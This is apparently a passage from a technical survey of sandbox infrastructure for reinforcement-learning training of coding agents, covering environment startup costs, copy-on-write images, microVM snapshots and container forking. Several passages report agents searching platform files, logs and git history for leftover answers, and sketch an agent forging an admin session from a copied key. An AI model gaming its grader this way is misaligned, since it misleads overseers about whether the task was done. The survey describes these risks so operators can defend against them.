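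Exploration sandboxes probably matter less because a rollout gets its first sandbox long before the learner needs the result. Validation comes last, so a delay there is more likely to occur while the learner is already waiting. In every row of the table, running the tests took a larger share of step time (8% to 38%) than getting a fresh sandbox did, so a shorter test suite might save more time than a faster sandbox. The share for tests in the last row is probably too low, because the method used for those runs understated it by 18% to 34% in a calibration.

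The table excludes part of the production campaign in which the trainer ran the tests again before passing each batch to the learner. In that part, getting grading sandboxes took 11.8% of step time and running tests took 56.5%. The repeated tests accounted for most of both, so the number of test runs can matter as much as how long each one takes.

The shares do not predict how much time faster sandboxes would save, so a share of 6% does not imply a possible speedup of 6%. Suppose a learner needs two more rollouts, which finish after 98 and 100 seconds. Making only the second one six seconds faster saves two seconds, because the learner still has to wait for the first. Faster sandboxes can also save more time than their share suggests, because a rollout that finishes early makes room for the next one.

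In other periods the delay has no effect. In the controlled runs for the prewarming experiment, the learner did not wait for data in 41% of steps with fresh grading sandboxes. The queue to the learner was full 25% of the time, which stopped rollout generation. Faster sandboxes would not have helped at those times. The engineers nearly eliminated the grading wait by starting environments in advance, but they could not establish a lasting speedup.

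Amazon's results therefore do not support the claim that creating environments is generally the main limit on training throughput. But they come from one cluster, using an asynchronous trainer and mostly Python repair tasks, and environment creation matters far more under other conditions.

### Short rollouts and synchronous steps

Waiting for fresh environments slows training more when rollouts are short. If a trainer keeps *M* rollouts in progress, each with *w* seconds of work and *c* seconds of waiting for sandboxes, it completes *M*/(*w* + *c*) rollouts per second. When each rollout needs one exploration environment and one validation environment, each with an image pull, *c* is 34.8 seconds. The waits then reduce the rate by 5.5% for rollouts with 10 minutes of work and by 37% for rollouts with one minute. The formula assumes that the model can serve more rollouts when sandboxes arrive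 sooner. If the GPUs running the model are already fully occupied, the loss is smaller.

Synchronous training makes the delay harder to hide. Graviet and colleagues cite *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that environments can dominate rollout time. The paper describes a training system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba. It first reports timings for training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, with 128 coding rollouts per step. The trainer had to pull an image and start a container before a rollout could begin.

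Five successful training steps averaged 366 seconds each. Generating the model's output took 54% of that time, the update 23%, and environment startup 15%, or about 55 seconds. In another five steps, where some environments timed out, the average rose to 513 seconds and startup took 78% of rollout time.

Amazon measured at most 0.9% for exploration sandboxes, much lower than the 15% here. The comparison is loose because the clusters and methods differ, but request timing probably explains much of the gap. In a synchronous step, all the rollouts start together after an update, so their image pulls compete for the same network and disks, whereas an asynchronous trainer can start them at different times.

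A synchronous step has to wait for its slowest rollout, so even rare slow starts can delay many steps. If 1% of environments start very slowly, independently of each other, the chance that a step with 128 rollouts contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. If only 0.1% are slow, the chance is still about 12%. A short median creation time therefore doesn't prevent long delays if the slowest creations take minutes.

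Gao and colleagues also found such delays in production, where startup sometimes took hundreds of seconds. The main causes were many simultaneous image pulls saturating the network and container launches competing for processors and disks. In a training run on more than 3,000 GPUs, long startup failures occurred in seven of 60 steps. If failures were that frequent in the smaller test and each added the same 147 seconds, the average step would take about 17 seconds longer, or roughly 5%. Ordinary startup would then take more time in total than the failures, although the failures are much easier to notice.

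The developers stored copies of the images inside their own network and added a cache that spreads requests over several machines. After the change, more than 99.99% of startups succeeded, and more than 99.99% took less than a minute. Among hundreds of thousands of startups, no more than ten were still very slow. Much of the problem therefore came from how images reached the machines, and the team could solve it without reusing any environment.

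The system can also start more rollouts than it needs and stop the rest once enough have finished. In a test on mathematics tasks, this made the rollout stage up to 1.62 times as fast. It reduces waiting but reserves more machine time, since the discarded rollouts also use sandboxes. It may also favour tasks and solutions that take little time, because slow rollouts are the most likely to be discarded.

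In the large run, the learner still had to wait for enough rollouts, even with asynchronous training. The longest step took an hour and a half, and the learner's GPUs were idle for up to 62% of a step. Gao and colleagues estimate that eliminating this waiting would have cut training time by at most 22%. That figure includes waits caused by very long model outputs and by rollouts with many more actions than average, so the part due to environments must be smaller.

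### Bursts and shared cluster services

A cluster can have thousands of free processors and still be slow to create a sandbox. In a Kubernetes cluster, a central server receives each request and passes it to admission webhooks, which are small services that check or modify it. A scheduler then chooses a machine, the network assigns an address, and the machine starts the container. Every job on the cluster depends on these same services.

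Yan and colleagues requested 10,000 small sandboxes at once, with all images cached. Half were usable after 116 seconds and the last after 308, although a single sandbox takes only a few seconds to create. Peng and colleagues report a milder case, in which 1,000 simultaneous sandboxes took an average of 11.75 seconds each, again with the images already on the machines. Caching reduces the work on each machine but doesn't shorten the queue for the shared services.

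Much of the wait at Amazon comes from the service deliberately spacing out its requests, because sending them all at once can leave fewer sandboxes usable. For example, agent-sandbox, an open-source sandbox manager for Kubernetes, delivered 1,124 of 10,000 sandboxes in its default configuration. It delivered all of them after the engineers added pacing and retries.

One evaluation job on Amazon's service overwhelmed the admission webhooks, which ran as a single copy with 384 MiB of memory. Sandbox creation failed for that job and others on the cluster. The team then ran three larger copies and limited the request rate. In a later series, the team created 38,377 sandboxes with no admission errors, but these sandboxes were much smaller and the load was different, so the result does not show how much each change helped.

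Network addresses can also run short on individual machines. In one test, the default scheduler placed up to 65 of 1,000 new sandboxes on the same machine, and 254 of the 1,000 failed to get an address at the first attempt. When the engineers spread another 1,000 sandboxes so that no machine received more than three, none failed, and 99% were ready within 8 seconds, down from 57. The engineers ran each arrangement only once, so other activity on the cluster may have influenced the result. But spreading sandboxes means more machines need a copy of the image. In this test, 263 machines had to pull it, while every machine used in the default placement already had it cached.

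Retries can make an overloaded cluster worse. When a slow request times out and the trainer sends another, the cluster may still complete the first, leaving a sandbox that nobody uses. In a stress test of an early version of Amazon's service, at least 4,181 of these surplus sandboxes accumulated. The current version tracks each accepted request until it has delivered or deleted the sandbox.

Deleting environments also creates load. Before building its own service, Amazon's team used a managed one that limited each account to 30 stop requests per second. When many Python and mathematics rollouts finished together, stop requests reached about 117 per second, including retries, and rollouts timed out. Using a fresh environment for each check, instead of grading in the agent's own sandbox, doubles the number of stop requests as well as the number of environments created.

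Such failures can cost far more than the sandboxes. In one of Amazon's production campaigns, only 69.5% of attempts to start a rollout obtained a sandbox. The failures were concentrated in 12 of the 39 runs, which had trouble with admission and repeated many requests. The other 27 runs obtained 99.7% of the sandboxes they asked for.

Yan and colleagues put upper bounds on the GPU time lost in ten incidents. The incidents involving sandboxes in the four production campaigns wasted at most 324 to 473 GPU-hours, depending on the method of estimation, or 1.5% to 2.2% of the campaigns' total. The webhook failure during the evaluation job wasted at most 973 to 1,145 GPU-hours. At list prices, that is about $20,000 or more, thousands of times the machine cost of creating the 6,000 environments in the example.

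## Copy-on-write filesystems and image loading

On Amazon's cluster, creating a container took about four times as long when the machine had to download and unpack the image as when it already had a copy. Two techniques reduce this work while still giving every check a fresh disk. Copy-on-write storage lets all the environments on a machine share one copy of the image, and on-demand loading lets an environment start before most of its image has arrived.

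### Shared images and private layers

A container image is a stack of read-only layers, each of which holds the differences from the layer below. Docker's *Storage drivers*, part of the documentation for a widely used container program, explains that each new container gets one thin writable layer on top of the stack. Programs inside the container see all the layers merged into one directory tree. What happens to a file depends on the operation:

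- **Read:** The filesystem uses the copy in the highest layer that has one. If no program in the container has changed the file, that copy is in the shared image, and the read takes no extra disk space.
- **First write:** The filesystem copies the whole file from the image into the container's private layer and changes the copy. This container now sees the new version, while all the others still see the original.
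- **Deletion:** The filesystem can't remove a file from a read-only layer. Overlayfs, the Linux filesystem that merges the layers, instead records the removal in the private layer, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The record, a whiteout, hides the file below it.

The private layer holds every change to the image's files, including deletions. If an agent overwrites the test runner, deletes a library and leaves a script in a system directory, the image itself stays the same. Replacing the private layer with an empty one undoes all three changes. This takes little time even for a large image, because it doesn't require copying the image.

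### Disk space for 100 environments

Suppose that 100 environments on one machine start from a 6 GB image, about the size that Huang and colleagues give for sampled Python images at DeepSeek, and that each environment changes 5 MB. With a full copy of the image for each environment, the machine needs 600 GB. With copy-on-write, it needs one image plus the private layers:

$$6\ \text{GB} + 100 \times 5\ \text{MB} = 6.5\ \text{GB}$$

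This is about 1% of the space, and another environment adds 5 MB instead of 6 GB.

The saving shrinks if programs make small changes to large files, because the first write copies the whole file. Docker warns that even changing a file's owner or permissions can trigger the copy. If a setup script changes the owner of every file in a 2 GB directory, each private layer can grow by 2 GB, and the 100 environments then need about 206 GB. The formula also leaves out log files, which Docker stores separately. At DeepSeek, an agent ran a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform's record of its output grew to tens of gigabytes.

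The example also assumes that many environments use the same image, but in training they often don't. Huang and colleagues found that a container image typically served only three sandboxes within a job, and a microVM image only one. With three environments per image, the same calculation gives about 2 GB per environment instead of 65 MB, and more if the three run on different machines. The images and other environment files that DeepSeek used in one week came to more than 130 TB, far more than one machine can store.

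DeepSeek lets environments share more data by splitting each one into a base image with the operating system's files, a workspace with the task's repository and dependencies, and toolkits such as the agent's own software. The platform stacks these read-only layers when it creates the sandbox. Two tasks can share a base image even if their repositories differ, and updating a toolkit requires rebuilding only that toolkit's layer. Supporting this layering for containers required 30 lines of changes to Docker's code.

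The usual alternative to shared layers is to unpack an archive of the workspace and tools inside every sandbox. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by replaying a recorded sequence of commands, so that differences in model output could not affect the result. All the tasks finished in 45 minutes with shared layers and in 79 minutes with archives. The archives also caused about 5.5 times as much disk writing.

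### Loading image data on demand

A sandbox reads only a small part of its image, ranging from 4.2% for JavaScript to 13.3% for Go in DeepSeek's samples. Eager pulling, the conventional method, downloads and unpacks the whole image before the container can start. With on-demand loading, the machine attaches the image from shared storage and fetches data when a program reads it.

DeepSeek keeps its images in 3FS, a cluster-wide filesystem that handles large reads well but is slow at small, scattered ones. For containers, each machine therefore downloads the image's metadata (file names, sizes and locations) in advance, so searching a directory does not use the network. The kernel combines reads of neighbouring data into larger requests, and all writes go to a private layer on the local disk.

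Huang and colleagues tested the design by starting 8,192 containers across ten machines for a real evaluation job.

| Image loading | Time to finish all tasks | Disk writes per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Eager pulling | more than 60 minutes | more than 1,600 GB |
| On demand | about 35 minutes | about 700 GB |
| Image already on the machine | about 35 minutes | about 600 GB |

Eager pulling increased the completion time by a factor of 1.7, and on-demand loading reduced total disk writes by 57%. Those totals include about 600 GB that each machine wrote even when it already had every image. Excluding this baseline, on-demand loading reduced the writes from image loading by roughly 90%, from about 1,000 GB per machine with eager pulling to about 100 GB.

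*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026), a paper on a training framework from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports a similar reduction with Nydus, an open-source tool for on-demand loading. The test started containers from 100 SWE-bench Verified images that were not yet on the machine. Full downloads moved 21.6 GB over the network and wrote 65.6 GB to disk, while on-demand loading moved 1.59 GB and wrote 5.29 GB. The median startup time fell from 2.66 to 1.57 seconds, and the slowest start became 23 times as fast. The improvement in the slowest case probably matters more, since a synchronous training step has to wait for its last environment.

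On-demand loading gave no benefit when the machine already had the image data. It can only shorten sandbox setup, and Du and colleagues found that setup took 2.3% of the average duration in 3,699 training rollouts, while the agent's own work took 91.3%. Preparing images in advance had a larger effect than changing how machines load them. Sandbox setup took a median of about one second with a prebuilt image, compared with 36 seconds when the framework built the environment for each sandbox.

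### Slower reads after startup

On-demand loading moves some of the waiting from startup into the rollout or the tests. A program that opens a library not yet on the machine has to wait for the network. Du and colleagues measured lower read speeds for data that had not yet been fetched than for data in a fully downloaded image. An agent that searches every file in a large repository may lose much of the time saved at startup, and a short validation may spend much of its run fetching the test suite.

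The delay could also affect the reward. A test that normally takes 55 seconds fails a 60-second limit if its files arrive six seconds late, even though the patch is correct. An operator can reduce this risk by loading the files that tests need before starting the timer, or by setting a longer limit.

Running sandboxes also continue to depend on the shared storage, whereas a container with a complete local image no longer needs the server that supplied it. DeepSeek's results rely on tens of storage servers, each with 20 solid-state drives and two 400-gigabit network connections. A smaller cluster with slower storage might not match the speed of local images. DeepSeek's microVMs also cache fetched data on the local disk, so the machine does not have to fetch it over the network again after dropping it from memory.

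### SWE-MiniSandbox

A container runtime also sets up networking, resource limits and other features that a Python repair task may not need. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the container with a private directory for each task. It gives the task its own mount namespace, which is a separate list of attached filesystems and their locations, and then uses the Linux command chroot to make the private directory the root directory for the task's processes.

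SWE-MiniSandbox stores the repository and a Python virtual environment, which holds the project's packages, as compressed archives. For each task it unpacks both into the private directory instead of using copy-on-write, although the researchers plan to explore a layered filesystem. Private copies are practical because a typical virtual environment takes only about 100 MB and all tasks share a Python installation. For 100 tasks the packages would take about 10 GB, not much more than the 6.5 GB in the earlier example, but the machine has to write all of it before the agents can start.

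The researchers trained three small models with reinforcement learning, once with Docker containers and once with SWE-MiniSandbox. Each update used 128 parallel environments, and the standard container-based grader scored all the resulting models.

| Measure | Containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for SWE-bench Verified | 605 GB | 89 GB |
| Storage for SWE-smith, a training set | 295 GB | 13.5 GB |
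| Average setup time | 89–91 s | 23–24 s |
| Score before and after training, 3B model | 5.2% → 8.6% | 5.8% → 9.2% |
| Score before and after training, 7B model | 7.8% → 12.4% | 7.0% → 11.8% |
| Score before and after training, SWE-agent 7B model | 13.4% → 16.4% | 13.4% → 16.8% |

The final scores differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, or three of the 500 test tasks, but such short runs, with one pass over 1,600 tasks, could have missed a small difference. The storage comparison for SWE-smith may also be too favourable, because it counts all 50,000 tasks, while the team kept only the roughly 20,000 that worked with default installation commands.

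SWE-MiniSandbox's advantage in setup time depends heavily on the container system it is compared with. The Docker containers, which ran on a single server with 32 processor cores, took around 90 seconds each to set up, whereas Amazon's containers took about four seconds with a cached image. A better container service could therefore remove much of the advantage. The advantage also nearly disappeared under heavy load. With 256 environments on one machine, setup took 116 seconds with SWE-MiniSandbox and 124 with containers, and the average rollout was slower with SWE-MiniSandbox (551 seconds compared with 431). Spreading the 256 environments over two machines reduced SWE-MiniSandbox's setup time to 21 seconds.

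Yuan and colleagues also built a grader on SWE-MiniSandbox and compared it with the standard one on the same patches from two models. It accepted 7 patches from one model and 11 from the other that the standard grader had rejected, and it never rejected a patch that the standard grader had accepted. The researchers trace all 18 disagreements to known compromises in their grader, which omits some tests that would not run in their environments and counts unexplained failures in nine tasks as passes. If this grader were used in training, all 18 patches would be wrongly rewarded.

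SWE-MiniSandbox isolates tasks less strongly than containers do, and its developers advise against using it for potentially malicious code or tasks that involve the kernel. Each sandbox also shares some of the host's directories, including the Python installation. If an agent can write to one of these, its changes remain after the sandbox's private directory is deleted, and the next task may start with them.

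### NitroBox

*NitroBox*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a system that keeps copy-on-write images but removes Docker's central daemon, the background program that manages every container on a machine. Each sandbox runs independently in its own Linux namespaces and does not need administrator rights. The developers also dropped features they considered unnecessary for reinforcement learning, such as support for several customers on one machine.

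The developers report that NitroBox creates sandboxes 10.6 times as fast as Docker, resets them 24.6 times as fast and deletes them 19.1 times as fast. In a training run of a 32-billion-parameter coding model with 32 parallel sandboxes, replacing Docker with NitroBox reduced the total time from 40.6 to 28.4 hours without changing the task pass rate. They give no figure for storage.

nitrobox's *Lightweight Linux namespace sandbox with persistent shell and instant reset*, the page of a software package that shares the name and most of the features, gives absolute times. On a desktop processor, creating a sandbox took 25 milliseconds compared with 320 for Docker, and resetting one took 16 milliseconds compared with 605. All sandboxes share the image layers, and a reset moves the private layer aside, provides an empty one and restarts the shell.

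Savings of under a second per operation are too small to explain why the training run was 12.2 hours shorter. With 32 sandboxes in parallel, that is about 390 hours of sandbox time. If NitroBox saved about one second per environment, the run would have needed more than a million environments. Docker was probably much slower under load than in the single-sandbox test. In the package's own benchmark, with 16 tasks running at once, removing a sandbox took an average of 15.6 seconds with Docker and 1.1 seconds with NitroBox.

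That benchmark finished in 16 minutes instead of 33, and 82 of 88 tasks passed with each system. However, it replayed known solutions rather than waiting for a model, so the time saved would probably be a smaller share of a real rollout.

### State outside the private layer

Discarding the private layer restores only the files that came from the image. For example, a web server that has loaded a changed settings file will keep using those settings until the operator restarts it or deletes the container.

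A system that preserves or copies a running environment has to handle processes separately from files. Dong and colleagues give each copy of a running sandbox the original's process state and an isolated view of the files. DeepSeek likewise saves the memory of a paused microVM in a separate snapshot.

Some files are also stored outside the private layer. Docker recommends keeping databases and other frequently written data in volumes, which are storage areas that several containers can share and that keep their contents after the containers are gone. Similarly, nitrobox can attach a host directory as read-only, writable or copy-on-write. With the writable option, the agent changes the host's own files, and a reset does not restore them.

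Changes to external services persist too. If the agent added a row to a database on another machine or uploaded a package to a shared server, the row or package will still be there when a new environment connects to the same service. A fresh disk therefore gives the agent a fresh environment only if the operator also restarts the processes and either resets or cuts off everything else the agent could change.

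### What a snapshot preserves

An operator can save the private layer instead of deleting it. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the training environments by installing dependencies and fixing errors in an ordinary sandbox. When the environment works, the agent calls a function named pack_diff, which saves the changes since the starting image as an incremental disk snapshot. The platform can later start new sandboxes from this snapshot, so it does not need a separate system for building images.

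But the snapshot also contains whatever else the builder left on the disk. An agent that builds an environment may need the reference fix to confirm that the tests work. If it leaves the fix in a temporary directory, every sandbox started from the snapshot has a copy of the answer.

Huang and colleagues use separate accounts for the agents that build environments and those that solve tasks. The platform also removes leftover build data from the writable layer before saving the snapshot. This precaution seems justified, since agents in DeepSeek's sandboxes have searched the platform's files and logs for leftover answers.

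The cleaning has to happen before the save because deleting a file afterwards only hides it in the next layer. Docker notes that the file remains in the earlier image layer and still counts toward the image's size. If the file contains the answer, an agent would not normally see it in the merged directory tree, but any sandbox started from the earlier layer would include it.

A repository can contain the answer even if the builder leaves nothing behind. Git, the standard version-control program, stores a project's history alongside its files, and that history may include the commit that fixed the bug. Du and colleagues found agents reading this history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% before they added a defence. Their system reduces the history to a single commit while the agent works, then restores it before grading because some checks need the full history.

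## MicroVM snapshots and forks of running containers

A private disk layer gives each environment its own files almost immediately, but in many tasks the agent also works with a running program, such as a database, a browser or a web server. That program has to start and load its data before it can answer requests, which can take longer than creating the sandbox. An operator can avoid repeating this work by copying the program while it runs, including its memory. The operator can either save a whole microVM to files and restore it later, or fork a running container, which creates a second container that continues from the same point.

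### Services that start more slowly than sandboxes

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives an extreme example from chip design. Its agents use Innovus, a commercial chip-layout program, and sometimes need a second copy of a session. Copying a session usually means saving it to disk, which took 11.4 seconds, then starting another Innovus process and loading the file, which took 75.1 seconds. For a larger chip, the two steps took 185.7 seconds. Amazon creates a container from a cached image in about four seconds, so a faster sandbox would have made little difference here.

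Coding agents have a milder form of the problem. In one test, Dong and colleagues returned an agent to an earlier point by copying its files back and rebuilding its processes, which took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying files took 4% of that time, restarting the agent's program and reloading its indexes took 45%, and rerunning its earlier commands took 51%.

Saving a prepared service pays off only if enough environments use it. If preparing and saving the service takes *P* seconds, each restore takes *r*, and each start from scratch takes *c*, then *n* environments start sooner in total when

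$$P + nr < nc$$

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues shows why *P* matters. Their agents repaired chip layouts with KLayout, a program that checks a layout for rule violations. On the largest design, one round of repairs took 8,527 seconds when KLayout started from scratch for each attempt, but 49.3 seconds when each attempt ran in a fork of a container with KLayout already loaded. The forked round was 173 times as fast, excluding preparation. Ten forked rounds took 9,032 seconds including preparation, which implies that preparation took about 8,540 seconds, roughly as long as a conventional round. Forking would therefore have saved no time on a single round, but it made the ten rounds 9.4 times as fast overall.

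In training, if each of the eight rollouts in a group uses one environment for exploration and another for validation, a single update could use the same snapshot 16 times. Saving a snapshot should therefore be worthwhile for most services that are slow to start. Snapshots help much less with a Python repair task that needs no running service.

### Saving and restoring a microVM

Firecracker is an open-source program for running microVMs, and DeepSeek's platform uses it. Saving and restoring a microVM with a running service involves six steps:

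1. The operator starts the microVM, launches the service and waits until it answers requests.
2. The operator pauses the microVM so that nothing inside it changes during the save.
3. Firecracker writes the contents of memory to one file and the state of the virtual processors and devices to another.
4. The operator keeps a copy of the disk as it was at the pause.
5. For each new environment, another Firecracker process recreates the processors and devices from the state file and attaches the saved memory and a private copy of the disk.
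6. The microVM resumes, and its programs continue from where they stopped.

Firecracker's *snapshot support* documentation treats the memory file, the state file and any disk files as one snapshot. The files have to match because the memory contains cached file data and open files that refer to the disk. The *Snapshot XML format* documentation for libvirt, a common tool for managing virtual machines, warns that restoring memory after the disk has changed is likely to corrupt data.

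The restored microVM also depends on network devices and disks outside the snapshot. Firecracker looks for the devices under their original names and the disks at their original paths. An operator running many copies on one machine therefore has to give each copy its own version of those names and paths.

A microVM can resume before all its memory is loaded. Firecracker's *handling page faults on snapshot resume* describes one method, in which a separate process supplies each page (a small fixed-size block of memory) when the guest tries to use it. This shortens the restore but moves some of the loading into the first commands, much as on-demand image loading does for files. A benchmark that stops timing when the microVM resumes will not include that delay.

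### Forking a running container

Linux can already fork a single process, and the copy shares the original's memory until one of them writes to it. But this fork copies only the thread that calls it, and it makes the new process a child of the old one. A browser with many threads and processes would probably crash or hang if copied this way.

Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *BunshinRL*, a paper from the University of California, San Diego, extend the idea to a whole container. Their system works as follows:

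1. It briefly freezes every process in the source container, takes a snapshot of the files, and records the processes, threads, open files and processor registers.
2. It creates a separate container and rebuilds the same tree of processes there. Inside the new container, each process has the same process number as the original.
3. A kernel module maps the source's memory pages into the new processes and protects them against writing. When either side first writes to a page, the kernel gives the writer a private copy.
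4. Each new container reads unchanged files from the shared snapshot and writes to its own private layer.
5. The system restores connections between programs inside the container and closes connections to the outside, which each copy must open again.

The freeze lasts only long enough to copy the records and the page tables, which list where each memory page is stored. The application's data stays in place. The graphical desktop also runs inside the container, so each copy has its own windows, cursor and clipboard.

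Changing the kernel requires administrator rights, which users of shared clusters often lack. Guo and colleagues built TimeTravelContainer on gVisor, a program that performs the work of a Linux kernel for the containers it runs. gVisor keeps the list of processes, the open files and the network connections in its own memory, so TimeTravelContainer can copy them without administrator rights or changes to the machine's kernel.

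DeltaBox is designed for tree search, in which an agent tries several continuations from one point and often returns to an earlier point. Dong and colleagues found that on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of file data changed between consecutive steps, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. After each command, it forks the agent's process and keeps the copy frozen as a template. It also makes the current file layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top. Meanwhile, CRIU, a Linux tool for saving running processes, writes the process state to disk as a backup. To go back, DeltaBox switches to the earlier file layers and forks the matching template.

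### Checkpoint, restore and fork times

The three systems copy different things, and their developers tested them on different work.

| | DeltaBox | BunshinRL | TimeTravelContainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it copies | the agent's processes and the task's repository | a container's processes, files, internal connections and desktop | a container's processes, files and internal network state |
| What the copies share | unchanged memory and files, one microVM's kernel | unchanged memory and files, the host's kernel | unchanged memory and files, one supervising gVisor program |
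| Reported time | checkpoint 10.83 ms; restore 1.86 or 9.29 ms; fork 0.55–5.1 ms per copy | no fork time in seconds | fork 1.03 and 3.01 s |
| Workload | recorded tree searches on SWE-bench Verified | desktop and web tasks | Innovus sessions for two chips |
| Main baselines | CubeSandbox, E2B, CRIU with file copying | CRIU, AgentENV | saving and reloading in Innovus |

DeltaBox's times are averages over recorded searches with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores each. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds but adds no delay, because the work happens while the agent waits for the model. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds if the template is still in memory and 9.29 if DeltaBox uses the copy on disk. On the same workload, CubeSandbox took 840 milliseconds per checkpoint and 644 per restore, and E2B, another microVM service, took 1,072 and 425. Across 12 complete searches, checkpoints and restores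 added 1–2% to the total time with DeltaBox, 64–86% with E2B and 74–104% with CubeSandbox.

DeltaBox's fastest restores require the agent process to have a single thread and no child processes at the checkpoint. Otherwise DeltaBox uses the CRIU copy, so the 1.86-millisecond figure does not apply to a running browser or database.

Guo and colleagues used a more demanding measure, the time until a copied program of several gigabytes answered a query. Forking was 84 times as fast as saving and reloading for the smaller chip and 62 times for the larger one. But the baseline is the chip-design program's own save function, so the result does not show how TimeTravelContainer compares with other sandboxes.

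Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues evaluated BunshinRL by replaying the same recorded rollouts on every system and timing an epoch, one pass through the training tasks. On the desktop tasks of the OSWorld benchmark, an epoch took 1.3 times as long with CRIU as with BunshinRL, and 1.2 times as long with AgentENV, a Firecracker-based system made for training the Kimi K3 model.

AgentENV also forks quickly, so slow forking does not explain its longer epoch. The researchers attribute the difference to processor scheduling. A desktop environment runs about 40 processes, and many environments shared a server with only 64 hardware threads. In a microVM, the guest kernel schedules those processes on virtual processors, and the host then schedules the virtual processors on real ones. The slowdown would probably be smaller with fewer environments per hardware thread.

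### Memory as the copies diverge

Copies share less memory the longer they run. Guo and colleagues measured a total of 7.5 GB for six copies of an Innovus session for the smaller chip immediately after forking, compared with 25.1 GB for separately loaded sessions. After each session had checked and edited the design, the totals were 12.2 and 27.9 GB. The saving fell from 70% to 56%, and for the larger chip from 72% to 34%. An operator who plans capacity from the figures just after forking could run out of memory later.

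Desktop environments show a similar benefit. For one OSWorld environment and its 16 forks, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues report memory use of 10.0 GB with BunshinRL, 12.3 GB with AgentENV and 17.8 GB with CRIU, which gives every copy its own memory. Each further fork added about 0.5 GB with BunshinRL or AgentENV and about 1 GB with CRIU.

These savings can determine how many rollouts fit on a machine. In a test with web tasks from the WebArena benchmark, each container held an online shop, its database and a browser. A full batch of CRIU copies did not fit in the server's 256 GB, so the researchers had to use smaller batches. The epoch took 2.4 times as long with CRIU as with BunshinRL, partly because of the smaller batches and partly because CRIU forks more slowly.

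### The effect on GPU use

Dong and colleagues estimate how much a faster fork would help synchronous training. They calculate the share of a training step in which the GPUs are busy as

$$U = \frac{T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{sandbox}} + T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}$$

where the three times are for generating the model's output, updating the model and creating all the sandboxes. With 16 or 64 rollouts, they obtain 95–97% for DeltaBox, 66–67% for E2B and 47–57% for CubeSandbox.

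These results depend on very short steps. With 64 rollouts, the model update took 4.51 seconds, and the other published figures imply a little over three seconds for generation and about nine seconds for CubeSandbox to create the sandboxes. If generation took ten minutes, as it might for a long coding task, the GPUs would still be busy for 98.5% of the step with the same nine-second delay. As with container startup, the time saved matters most when rollouts are short, though fast forks also help an agent that needs many of them within one rollout. The calculation holds only if every sandbox starts as quickly as in the test, which may not be true on a busy cluster.

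### CubeSandbox under a burst of requests

CubeSandbox, open-source software from Tencent, creates sandboxes by restoring microVM snapshots. Yan and colleagues compared it with Amazon's service. When they requested one sandbox at a time, CubeSandbox restored a small template, with a quarter of a processor and 1 GiB of memory, in 0.08 seconds. Amazon's service took a median of 2.18 seconds to create a container, but that container had one processor and 2 GiB of memory, so the tests were not quite alike.

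When 16 client programs requested a total of 10,000 sandboxes, 7,740 of CubeSandbox's microVMs completed their first command. In another run, where clients retried the first command if it failed, 8,860 microVMs became usable. The best run delivered 8,943 of the 9,843 sandboxes requested, half of them within 33 seconds. Amazon's service, described earlier, took 116 seconds to deliver half but delivered all 10,000.

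The deployment may have put CubeSandbox at a disadvantage. Yan and colleagues ran its microVMs inside other virtual machines, where CubeSandbox's built-in check that a guest is ready did not work. They turned the check off, so clients could send a command before the guest was ready. They also spent more time tuning their own service, and they say that their CubeSandbox deployment may be suboptimal. The missing sandboxes show that a fast single restore does not guarantee reliable delivery when many sandboxes are requested at once, but they are not evidence of a general limit of microVM snapshots.

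The 0.08 seconds is also far below the 0.64 seconds that Dong and colleagues measured for a CubeSandbox restore. They used an older release, and their microVM contained a coding agent that had already loaded its data. Waiting for that agent's first response took more than half of the restore time. Restore times from different tests are comparable only if the snapshots are similar and the timing stops at the same event.

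### Isolation and density

A command that crashes the kernel, even by accident, stops every container on the machine. At DeepSeek, an agent's text search of every file under the root directory read a special kernel file, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In a microVM, the same command would have crashed only the guest's kernel.

A machine can run fewer sandboxes when they are more strongly isolated. Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek report running up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. They describe these as loads the platform has handled, not hard limits. A one-day sample from another machine peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. The two kinds of sandbox serve different tasks, so the fourfold difference does not mean that a microVM uses four times the memory of a container.

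Some of the extra memory is avoidable. A microVM can keep its own copy of file data that the host has already cached, and it does not automatically return memory it no longer needs. When DeepSeek let microVMs read image data directly from the host's cache, peak memory use on the host fell by 40.2%. Peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%, so the change suits machines that run out of memory before processor time.

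An operator can also combine the two kinds of isolation. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, which protects the physical machine but not the other containers in the same virtual machine. DeltaBox puts all the branches of a task in one microVM, so a branch that crashes the guest kernel stops the task's other branches but not other tasks.

BunshinRL uses ordinary containers, which its developers consider sufficient for web and desktop tasks. They suggest virtual machines for tasks that need special privileges, such as running containers inside the sandbox. TimeTravelContainer places gVisor between the agent's programs and the host kernel. Yan and colleagues did not adopt gVisor at Amazon, and note that it only partly supports the packet filter they use to block outgoing traffic.

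### Secrets, clocks and open connections

All copies of a snapshot are identical when they resume, which is useful when a trainer compares rollouts. But some of the copied data should differ between environments or should have changed since the snapshot was taken. *Working with snapshots*, the documentation for AWS Lambda MicroVMs, explains how to handle data that must be unique when several microVMs start from one snapshot.

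A program that chose its random seed before the snapshot produces the same random numbers in every copy. This can make verdicts more repeatable, but it can also hide an unreliable test. A test that fails for one seed in twenty will give the same result in every copy, so grading the patch again will not reveal the problem.

Secrets copied in a snapshot can undermine the separation between exploration and validation. Suppose a web application creates the key for its login sessions at startup, and the operator takes the snapshot afterwards. An agent with a shell in the exploration environment can read the key and use it to forge an administrator's session. If validation starts from the same snapshot, the forged session works there too, even though the environment is fresh and all the passwords are new. To prevent this, the operator would have to replace the key after each restore, which may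 require restarting the service and losing some of the time the snapshot saved.

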